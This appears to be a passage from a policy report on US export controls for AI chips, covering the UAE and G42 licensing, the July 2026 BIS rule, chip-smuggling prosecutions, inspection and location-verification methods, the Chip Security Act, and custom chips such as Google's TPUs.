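Microsoft accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE under its Biden-era licenses. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved newer GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s, with safeguards Microsoft calls "updated and stringent". Microsoft planned to put the new chips in its own data centers. An H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as an A100, so the two amounts together are equivalent to about 26,000 H100s. That is less than 1% of Microsoft's fleet at the end of 2025, and not quite enough for one 90-day training run of 10^26 operations.

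### The May 2025 framework and the direct sales

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and agreed to a much bigger project, a 5-gigawatt AI campus that G42 would build. Its capacity would be more than two and a half times what OpenAI reported for its entire fleet that year. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) described a plan, then under negotiation, for the UAE to import 500,000 top chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centers in the UAE would get the rest.

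The two governments made very little of the agreement public. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is a few paragraphs long and does not specify the number of chips. Its only security commitment is that the campus will meet "robust US security standards". A longer announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), reserves the computing power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud companies, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers.

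The administration followed that approach for some months. In October 2025 it approved chips for American companies in the UAE, such as Oracle, but not for G42. G42 told Semafor that it could safely own the chips (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*). Smith said the following month that G42's turn should come. He called Microsoft's own license a "first step" in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025).

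Later that November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized direct sales to G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The processor in a GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so each company's limit was roughly 88,000 H100e. That figure doubles if Commerce was counting GB300 modules, which contain two processors. Either way, G42 could buy more than three times as much computing power as Microsoft's disclosed licenses allowed it to ship to the UAE.

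The Biden administration had already quietly approved the direct sale of some Nvidia chips to G42 in 2024, as Semafor reported in *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024). But the 2025 approvals were large enough to let G42 or Humain train a frontier model on its own hardware.

### What the conditions consisted of, and who checked

Commerce said G42 and Humain would have to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and that BIS would monitor them continually. It added that BIS was still discussing the requirements with the companies, which suggests some details were unsettled when Commerce announced the approvals. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, January 2026) urged the government to publish the requirements, but it doesn't seem to have done so. This is normal, because American law generally keeps the terms of individual export licenses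 confidential, but it means outsiders can't compare G42's promises with Microsoft's.

The known conditions of the Gulf deals fall into five categories. Physical security keeps unauthorized people away from the servers and makes the chips harder to steal. Cybersecurity protects the systems, and any model weights on them, from intruders. Personnel rules determine who may work at a site, as in Microsoft's 2024 license. Customer screening determines who may rent the chips, and reporting lets officials know where the chips are and who is using them.

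G42 combines its measures in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. A company statement, *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, says this system would govern the new chips and had approval under Commerce and BIS guidelines. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* adds that the system draws on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls covering matters such as access rights, staff vetting and activity logs. An organization that follows the catalog should be harder to break into, but the catalog does not cover whether an AI model is dangerous.

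G42's offer in February 2026 was more unusual. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the company would voluntarily use "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications" (Combs (2026), *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). G42 would also build a "common operating picture", a shared monitoring system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was misusing its clusters. If the system works as Helberg described, officials would see more of G42's computing than current law lets them see of a hyperscaler's computing in Texas.

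It is unclear how much of this system exists. A month after the hearing, American and Emirati officials held the first interagency meeting of a working group they had promised to set up within 30 days of the May 2025 agreement. In a statement reprinted in UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*, they praised G42's security but said the company and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. By contrast, the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships* describes it in the present tense, as giving American partners continuous and verifiable visibility over the chips.

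The companies do most of the daily checking themselves. Microsoft has staff and auditors to enforce its license conditions, and G42 runs its own security system. BIS is supposed to check both, and has an export control officer in the UAE. But the head of BIS has said its enforcement side is short of staff, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). One officer can count the servers in a data center, but can't monitor what tens of thousands of chips are doing every day.

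In return for chips, the UAE offered investment as well as security commitments. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and it promised under the 2025 framework to match its AI data centers at home with investment in American ones. None of the known terms required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or to report a large training run. The closest provision is the "responsible AI" part of Microsoft's contract with G42, which Microsoft describes only in general terms.

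### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a category in its export rules for close partners such as South Korea and many European countries. This would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips, because BIS was enforcing it only for less trusted countries and for companies based in places such as China. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted a list of approved recipients, published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The table shows what the document allows, including access to License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which lets approved recipients get other sensitive goods, such as thermal cameras, without individual licenses.

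| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the military | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | n/a |
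| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, but they can ask to join the list | No, unless BIS lists them for it | n/a |

Core42 is G42's cloud computing business. The permission for both companies expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. BIS said that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list. It didn't define "U.S. companies." The Secretary of Commerce must decide on an application within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

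All five hyperscalers are on the list, but CoreWeave and Anthropic are not. Being American is therefore not enough to qualify, whereas it appears to be enough under the November 2026 rule for Southeast Asia and Brazil. But the listed American companies get permanent permission, without the regular shipment reports that the November rule requires for places such as Malaysia.

The rule also sets no limit on quantity. It omits both the figure of 500,000 chips a year and the division of chips between G42 and American companies. For about nine months, G42 can buy as many chips as it can pay for and Nvidia will supply. It will keep those chips after April 2027, so the expiry date gives BIS power mainly over later purchases.

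### Which duties survive without a license

Chips that go to G42 without a license are still subject to four kinds of obligation, none of which concerns how G42 protects its data centers.

The chips must stay with approved parties. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) points out that both the company that takes delivery and every end user must be on the approved list. G42 can't pass its servers on to an unlisted Emirati firm without a license. But export rules define an end user as someone who receives and uses the goods, and a customer who rents chips over the internet never receives them, so the requirement seems to restrict resale much more than rental.

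BIS's prohibitions on dangerous users and uses also remain. It stated that a place on the list doesn't override part 744 of its regulations, which includes the Entity List and the controls on weapons programs. (The move to the new country group did remove some restrictions on missile-related uses in the UAE.)

Chinese companies' operations in the UAE still need licenses for advanced chips, as they do elsewhere. Exporters must keep records of their shipments for five years.

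The other conditions depended on licenses. The July rule doesn't require G42 to meet any standard for guarding its buildings, protect model weights, vet its staff, check the identity of cloud customers or tell BIS how it uses the chips. G42 could in principle hire people whom the 2024 license barred from Microsoft's site, unless another law prohibited it. BIS also didn't explain what happens to the conditions on chips that had already arrived under a license. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advised exporters to find out whether they could restructure existing licensed shipments to use the new exceptions.

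Some duties survive outside export law. Microsoft can presumably still enforce its contract with G42, which doesn't depend on a license. After the rule came out, G42 promised to continue "maintaining rigorous safeguards". According to Helberg, G42's monitoring system was always voluntary, so the rule didn't cancel it. But G42 would apparently break no American rule by switching the system off, and BIS's best response would be to refuse to renew G42's permission in April.

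### The critics and the replies

In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the administration gave up control over compute and got very little in return. They say G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions that licenses placed on earlier shipments. Those licenses also limited Chinese companies' remote access to data centers in the UAE, and those limits are gone too. With less legal authority and less visibility, the US government may find it harder to protect model weights in the Gulf from theft. Leber and colleagues see no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

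Chris McGuire, a former White House official, objected mainly that the exports would worsen a severe shortage of AI chips in the United States, The Edge Singapore reported. He also called the UAE "a backdoor for China", but his main objection would apply even if every chip stayed where it was supposed to.

The Commerce Department defends the change mostly on diplomatic and military grounds. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran), its commitment to preventing diversion, and its renewed promise of matching investment. In the rule itself, BIS describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade.

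Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, replied that the change would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He may prove right in practice, because G42 has strong reasons to behave well before April 2027 and has already built much of the security system that the licenses called for. But neither reply changes what the rule requires. A good record on customs enforcement helps stop people from smuggling chips out of the UAE, but it doesn't prevent a customer in Shenzhen from using those chips remotely.

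The critics' point about remote access is weaker than it was in August, because the November 2026 rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies also applies in the UAE. But that rule doesn't bring back the conditions on security or staff.

Leber and colleagues concede that G42 may not be able to use its new freedom fully, because war in the region discourages investment and the company has less talent and capacity than the hyperscalers. They also accept that American ownership of G42 would give the US government more oversight. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment and, according to TNW, had made no final decision.

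Democrats in Congress suspect another motive. The minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee found that Emirati officials and entities had invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before the president took office. The staff also listed at least ten later decisions that helped the UAE. Helberg denies that the investment is connected to the chip approvals, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. According to TNW, there has been no finding of misconduct. The accusation matters for oversight because the next administration could easily withdraw a permission that depends on this one's goodwill.

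### Saudi Arabia still needs licenses

Humain and G42 got the same allowance on the same day, under the same announced conditions, but only G42 has since gained license-free access. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reported in July that no other country in the Middle East, including Saudi Arabia and Israel, had the UAE's new status. BIS doesn't seem to have extended it to Saudi Arabia since.

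Humain therefore still has to apply for chips, and BIS can add or tighten conditions each time. Humain also has no deadline for becoming American. Leber and colleagues expect Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for what the UAE got. If BIS agrees, it will again have to choose which security duties to write into the rule itself.

### What did going through Microsoft add?

CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* observes that the Gulf deals differ in how much control American companies have over operations and in how clear the rules are. At Microsoft's early sites, the company had a good deal of control and the rules were fairly clear. Microsoft owned the chips and ran the building, so an American official who suspected a violation could demand answers from a company in Washington State. If Microsoft broke its license, it would risk heavy fines and its supply of chips everywhere over sites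 that held less than 1% of its fleet.

The threat of losing future chips also works on G42, perhaps better, because G42 has an enormous campus to fill with them. But American courts can't reach most of G42's assets, and Washington might hesitate to punish a company whose chairman is a senior official of a military partner.

Microsoft was not a neutral inspector, however, because it owns part of G42, its president has sat on G42's board, and the two companies sell AI services together in the UAE. Microsoft had good reason to keep Chinese engineers out of its own buildings, but much less reason to report an embarrassing problem at G42.

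Selling chips directly to G42 may have given American officials more visibility than selling them to American hyperscalers. G42 offered officials a continuous view of its clusters because they didn't trust the company, and no hyperscaler is known to have made a similar offer. Officials seem to have treated an American headquarters as a partial substitute for monitoring. That makes sense if the worry is that China will get the chips, but not if the worry is what Microsoft or OpenAI might do with them.

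While licenses were necessary, BIS could have imposed much the same conditions on either kind of company, so the route mattered less than the conditions. The route matters more now because, even without a license, Microsoft has to answer a subpoena from Congress or an American court, while much of what officials can learn about G42 depends on G42's promises. That is probably why BIS wants G42 to become a US company. A change of owner would make G42 easier to sue, but officials would still need a separate rule to find out who is using its chips.

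## Who stands between the chipmaker and the final user?

An official who wants to know who is using a chip first has to find out who has it, and the company that designed the chip often doesn't know for certain. Several firms may own a chip before it reaches a data center. Hyperscalers usually buy through short chains of companies, but a smaller buyer's chips can pass through many firms. Most known cases of diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a country or user that export rules don't allow, began in those longer chains.

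### From the foundry to the tenant

Companies such as Nvidia design merchant chips, which are sold on the open market. TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia and bills it for them. Nvidia then sells the finished chips, often mounted on circuit boards, to companies that build servers. Foxconn and Quanta, both Taiwanese, build many of their servers to a large customer's specifications, while Dell and Supermicro sell under their own brands. A distributor may then buy servers in bulk, and a reseller may buy a few dozen from the distributor and install them for a client. The client may rent the chips to somebody else.

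| Firm | Whom it bills | What it usually knows about who gets the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Chip designer | The designer's name |
| Chip designer | Server maker, sometimes the final buyer | The server maker, and any final buyer the server maker names |
| Server maker | Final buyer or distributor | Where it ships the server |
| Distributor | Reseller | The reseller, and any end user the reseller names |
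| Reseller | Data center owner | The delivery address |
| Data center owner | Tenants | Who pays the rent, but not always who owns that company |

Most of these firms buy the goods from the previous firm in the chain and own them until the next sale. Some very large customers buy the chips directly from Nvidia and supply them to an assembler, which charges only for its work and never owns the chips.

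Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its direct customer, often an assembler, so its sales records may not identify the company that will use the chips, or even the right country. According to Nvidia's annual report, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue, or more than $23 billion, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, but goods shipped to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. Customers had centralized their invoicing there, which is legal and common. Using billing addresses to locate the chips would have put about $20 billion of hardware in the wrong country.

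Nvidia knows a good deal about its biggest final customers. Its executives say that hyperscalers account for half of data center revenue. Epoch AI points out that direct purchases alone could hardly add up to that share, because so much of Nvidia's hardware goes through intermediaries. The figure must therefore include chips that an assembler paid for. Nvidia can attribute such chips to Microsoft because the two companies negotiate enormous orders with each other, regardless of who sends the invoice.

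Suppose Microsoft orders 50,000 chips for a site in Texas. Microsoft and Nvidia agree on the order, Quanta builds the servers, and Microsoft installs them. An investigator could compare the records of three companies, all of which expect to do business with each other for years. Now suppose a new cloud company in Malaysia wants 512 chips, or 64 servers of the usual size. It asks a local reseller, which buys from a distributor, which buys from Supermicro, which buys from Nvidia. Nvidia may learn the cloud company's name only from a form that the three other firms have passed along. If the reseller lied, the distributor, Supermicro and Nvidia could all have accurate records of their own sales but the wrong name for the final user.

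A market with few final buyers can still have many middlemen. Concentrated buying limits the resale of chips to smugglers, because five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute and have little reason to resell new chips they are short of. It doesn't help much with the other 29%, where smugglers would look for chips.

The assemblers could be a useful place to check. They are few, they handle nearly every merchant chip, and they know which chips went into which server. Nvidia reported that two unnamed direct customers accounted for 39% of its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025. But an assembler's records are reliable only if the people who keep them are honest, and prosecutors have accused some of those people of helping to divert chips.

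### The main criminal cases

In the largest public case, American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two other men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert Supermicro servers with restricted chips to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes allegations that they used a pass-through company to hide the real customers, fabricated documents, and staged dummy equipment to mislead inspectors. The indictment does not charge Supermicro.

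One of them, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported in October. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) puts the scheme at $2.5 billion and reports that Liaw denies the charges. The court has moved his trial from November to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Despite Sun's plea, prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw.

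In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). If the charges hold up, some employees of the companies that were supposed to screen buyers were helping buyers the screening was meant to stop.

The table sets the Supermicro case beside two earlier ones that American and Singaporean authorities announced in 2025, and beside the Megaspeed investigation.

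| Case | Alleged route | Alleged volume | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | From the United States through a pass-through company to China | $2.5 billion | One guilty plea; Liaw denies the charges |
| Texas exporter, October 2024 to May 2025 | From the United States to China and elsewhere with false paperwork | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 |
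| Singapore fraud case | Servers sold to firms in Singapore, then sent to Malaysia and possibly beyond | About $390 million | Singapore charged three men in February 2025 |
| Megaspeed | Data centers in Southeast Asia; officials have not published a route to China | Officials have given no figure | Under investigation and on the Entity List; no reported charges |

In Singapore, prosecutors charged the three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use the servers. They used fraud law because Singapore doesn't directly enforce American export rules. A middleman outside the United States may therefore face punishment at home only if it also broke a local law.

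These are only some of the cases. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the current Trump administration into alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported in November 2026 that a Chinese national faced charges over 917 allegedly smuggled servers.

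### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that bought Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, enough for at most 64,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Megaspeed is therefore much smaller than any hyperscaler, but its chips could have supplied a frontier training run if they had all been in one place.

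According to the official joint statement of November 17, 2026, the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

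On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption that it will deny licenses to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any diversion had occurred. The paper found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

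Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Another of the listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Wong added that Singapore had earlier investigated the former chief executive and found no basis for prosecution.

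How much an inspection would reveal depends on which offense officials suspect. If Megaspeed's chips are missing, someone may have smuggled them to China. If they are all still in the racks, Chinese companies may have rented them remotely, which was largely legal before November 2026. An inspector who counted every server could rule out most smuggling but would learn nothing about who rented them.

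The dates also show how slowly officials learn about a buyer like this. Investigators requested Nvidia's sales records some time after opening the case, presumably because nobody routinely sent them to BIS. Then about 17 months passed between the inspection and the listing. Nvidia itself refused to sell much sooner, so the quickest penalty came from a private company.

### How many chips go astray?

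Nobody counts smuggled chips directly, so analysts rely on indirect evidence such as court cases, trade data and Chinese resellers' asking prices. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's range for the total through 2025, 300,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, is proportionally narrower, but the top is still more than five times the bottom.

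Smuggled chips made up roughly 1.5% to 8% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but they are a much larger share of the compute whose owners nobody has identified. By Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled, about a fifth of the compute in its "Other" category is actually in China. By its high estimate, nearly half is. An official who asked the companies in that category for their inventories would therefore have good reason to check the answers.

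The court cases account for only a fraction of these estimates. At 2025 prices, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s, or an eighth of Epoch AI's median. The share may be somewhat higher because newer chips do more work per dollar. Either most smuggling has never led to public charges, which would be normal for smuggling, or the estimates are too high. Agreement between separate estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because analysts often rely on the same few news reports and cases.

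### Asking sellers to check

The cheapest remedy is to make sellers find out more about their customers. In May 2025 BIS published a list of warning signs that a chip buyer may be a front, such as being founded after the export controls began or ordering chips for a data center that lacks the power to run them. A seller that ignores such signs can be liable even if nobody told it the buyer was a front.

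The power check is useful because a buyer can't easily fake an electricity supply. If the 917 servers that Tom's Hardware mentions each held the usual eight chips, they would contain about 7,300. At the 1,472 watts per GPU that CoreWeave reported, they would need nearly 11 megawatts, which a small office with an ordinary connection couldn't supply. A supplier could ask to see the buyer's contract with a utility.

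But sellers lose revenue when they turn away a suspicious customer, and a reseller may have no other customer of that size. Each firm also knows mainly about the next one in the chain. If the Malaysian cloud company in the earlier example were a front, the reseller would be the only seller likely to have visited it. The reseller might also have the least to lose, since a small reseller, unlike Dell, can close and reopen under another name.

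### Inspectors and registers

BIS can send an official to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be (an end-use check), but it has few people to send. In 2025, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS can also send agents from the United States, as it did for Megaspeed. In either case, it needs the host country's cooperation.

Statistics can make up for some of this. An inspector doesn't have to examine every server. If a fraction *f* of the servers is missing and the inspector picks *n* of them at random from the buyer's purchase records, the chance of finding at least one gap is

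P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 10% of a site's servers are missing and an inspector picks 30 at random to check, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 96%. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%, but at a site with 1,000 servers that would mean only ten were gone. An inspector could therefore detect large-scale diversion in an afternoon.

An inspection works only if the inspector chooses the servers and confirms that each one is genuine. The alleged dummy equipment in the Supermicro case shows why counting servers isn't enough. Recent Nvidia chips contain a secret key that can be used to identify them, so an inspector could switch on a sample of servers and test whether each chip can answer a cryptographic challenge. The check would be valid only for that day, because the servers could be moved afterward.

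A resale register would help track chips between visits. Every chip would have an entry under its serial number, and both the seller and the buyer would report each change of owner. If a reseller claimed to have sold 64 servers to a university and the university reported none, the mismatch would be obvious without another visit. The United States has no such register, although Sastry and colleagues proposed an international one in 2024.

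A register would matter more as today's chips get older. The hyperscalers bought millions of them in 2025, and when they eventually replace them, some will go to secondhand dealers and smaller buyers. Chips that once belonged to five companies could then have thousands of owners. A four-year-old chip is poor equipment for a frontier lab but good enough for a buyer who can't get anything newer. The main weakness of a register is that a dishonest owner can leave a chip listed at its old address or falsely report it scrapped, so officials would still need a way to check.

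### Can a chip show where it is?

Location verification would let officials check a chip from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the whole exchange takes time *T*, the chip can't be farther away than

d = c × T / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and return. Each millisecond of delay therefore adds 150 kilometers to the maximum distance.

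Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore and the chip should be just across the border in Johor. A reply in 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 600 kilometers. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. In practice it would take longer, because signals in optical fiber travel about a third more slowly than light in a vacuum and cables don't run in straight lines.

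An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, because the cause might be a congested network, a chip that took several milliseconds to compute its signature, or a chip that is far away, such as in Shenzhen. Officials could repeat the test and use the fastest result. They could also test from several servers, each of which would place the chip within a different circle, and look at where the circles overlap.

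How precise a location check must be depends on the site. One server in Singapore could easily confirm that a site in Johor is outside China. A site in northern Thailand, a few hundred kilometers or less from China, would have to reply within a millisecond or two, so it would need a trusted server very close by.

The method also assumes that nobody has copied the chip's key. Anyone with a copy could use another device near the trusted server to answer in the chip's place. A chip that isn't connected to the internet won't reply at all. Officials would have to treat a long silence as a reason to visit, and inspectors are scarce, but officials would at least know which sites to visit first. Finally, the test shows where a chip is but not who is using it. A chip in Johor passes whether its tenant is a Malaysian bank or a Chinese lab, and finding out what the chip is computing is a separate and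 harder problem.

Nvidia already has software that could do part of this. In December 2025 it described a tool that lets data center operators monitor their own chips, and Reuters reported that the tool could also estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Customers decide whether to install it. An honest company might do so to learn if someone has moved its servers, but a smuggler would not.

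Some buyers worry about such checks becoming compulsory. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over supposed tracking functions in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. A location test needn't let anyone read a customer's data or turn off a chip. But foreign customers would have to trust American companies' assurances that it doesn't, and some might prefer a supplier with fewer requirements.

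### What Congress may require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require verification for exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the verification, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. It is believable because the basic timing method is old and simple, though running it reliably for millions of chips would still take a lot of work.

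The bill doesn't necessarily require the timing method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on each exported chip. Commerce could choose among several kinds, including signals from the chip and periodic on-site audits. Newsroom America reports that the bill would also allow attestations, which are companies' own statements about where their chips are. If Commerce chose attestations alone, the law would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

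Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner could prepare for them. The objection is fair, but Commerce could fix the problem when it writes the rules. The deadline may do more harm than the audit wording. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers would sell more compute in 2027 than in all previous years combined, and Commerce could allow the exported share to ship without any mechanism.

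In July 2026, supporters moved to add the bill and two other export control measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for the chip measures on December 3. The defense bill text released on December 8 contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House could vote on the defense bill that week, but it was not yet law.

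Shepardson and Freifeld also cite Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticized the UAE deal, on two other provisions of the bill. One would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The other would direct Commerce to require companies to get a license for remote access to AI chips, which would give the November 2026 rule on rentals a firmer legal basis.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act covers only chips that someone exports or transfers abroad, which leaves a large gap. A server that Supermicro sells to a buyer in California would not need a mechanism, and a buyer who then smuggled it out of the country would be very unlikely to install one. To deal with re-exports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues consider the main source of China's restricted chips, Nvidia would have to build the mechanism into every chip it sells,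 including the millions it sells to American hyperscalers.

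## Do custom chips remove a checkpoint?

When American investigators wanted to know what Megaspeed had bought, they asked Nvidia. They could ask Nvidia the same thing about Microsoft and compare the answer with Microsoft's own records. The comparison is useful because Microsoft buys its chips at arm's length, from an independent company that keeps its own accounts. Google designs its TPUs itself, and until recently it put all of them in its own data centers, so the designer's records could not serve as an independent check on the buyer's.

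When a company switches from Nvidia's chips to its own, it mostly doesn't remove the outside records needed to count its chips. Google, for example, can't make a TPU alone, and its suppliers keep records too. But the public loses a lot of information, and custom chips make it harder to build safeguards into hardware.

### How much compute runs on custom chips?

Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* finds that around three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, while every other hyperscaler relies mainly on Nvidia. That share of Google's fleet at the end of 2025 is about 3.75 million H100e. The table gives public figures for the main custom chips.

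| Chip | Designer | Known volume | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google | About 2 million a year in 2024 and 2025; some analysts forecast over 4 million for 2026 | Google, its cloud customers and a growing number of outside buyers |
| Trainium | Amazon | About 1.4 million Trainium2 chips | Amazon and its cloud customers |
| MTIA | Meta | Hundreds of thousands | Meta |
| Maia | Microsoft | No reliable public figure | Microsoft |
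| OpenAI's own chip | OpenAI and Broadcom | First deployment due by the end of 2026 | OpenAI |

Amazon's Trainium2 chips amount to about 930,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Together with Google's TPUs, they total about 4.7 million H100e, nearly a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google had four fifths of that combined total. Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer chips of their own, according to Epoch AI. The concern therefore applies mainly to Google for now.

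The possibility that custom chips remove a checkpoint is becoming a bigger worry. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs with more than half as much total computing power as all the TPUs Google had at the end of 2025.

### From the design to the data center

Google decides what a TPU should do, and Broadcom, an American chip company, helps turn that into a design a factory can produce. TSMC makes the processors. One of three memory makers supplies high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A packaging plant joins the two. Broadcom sells the finished chips to Google, a manufacturer builds them into servers, and Google installs the servers and decides who uses them.

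| Stage | Who has a record of an Nvidia chip for Microsoft | Who has a record of a TPU for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Making the processor | TSMC | TSMC |
| Supplying the memory | The memory maker | The memory maker |
| Packaging | The packaging company | The packaging company |
| Selling the chip | Nvidia and its customer | Broadcom and Google |
| Building the server | The server maker | The server maker |
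| Using the chip | Microsoft and any tenant | Google and any tenant |

Google helps design its TPUs but still buys them from another company, Broadcom instead of Nvidia. TSMC's records are more informative for a TPU than for an Nvidia chip. An Nvidia chip might go to any of hundreds of customers, but through 2025 a TPU leaving the factory was almost certainly going to Google. An official could have tracked the growth of Google's TPU fleet through TSMC alone.

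An agency could also use the suppliers' records to check one company's figures against another's. Suppose Google reported receiving a million TPUs in a year, each needing eight stacks of memory. The memory makers should have supplied about eight million stacks, plus some for chips that failed testing. If they had supplied twelve million, either somebody was stockpiling memory or Google's figure was wrong. The same few suppliers serve all the big designers, so an agency that learned to do this for Google could do it for Amazon and Nvidia with little extra work.

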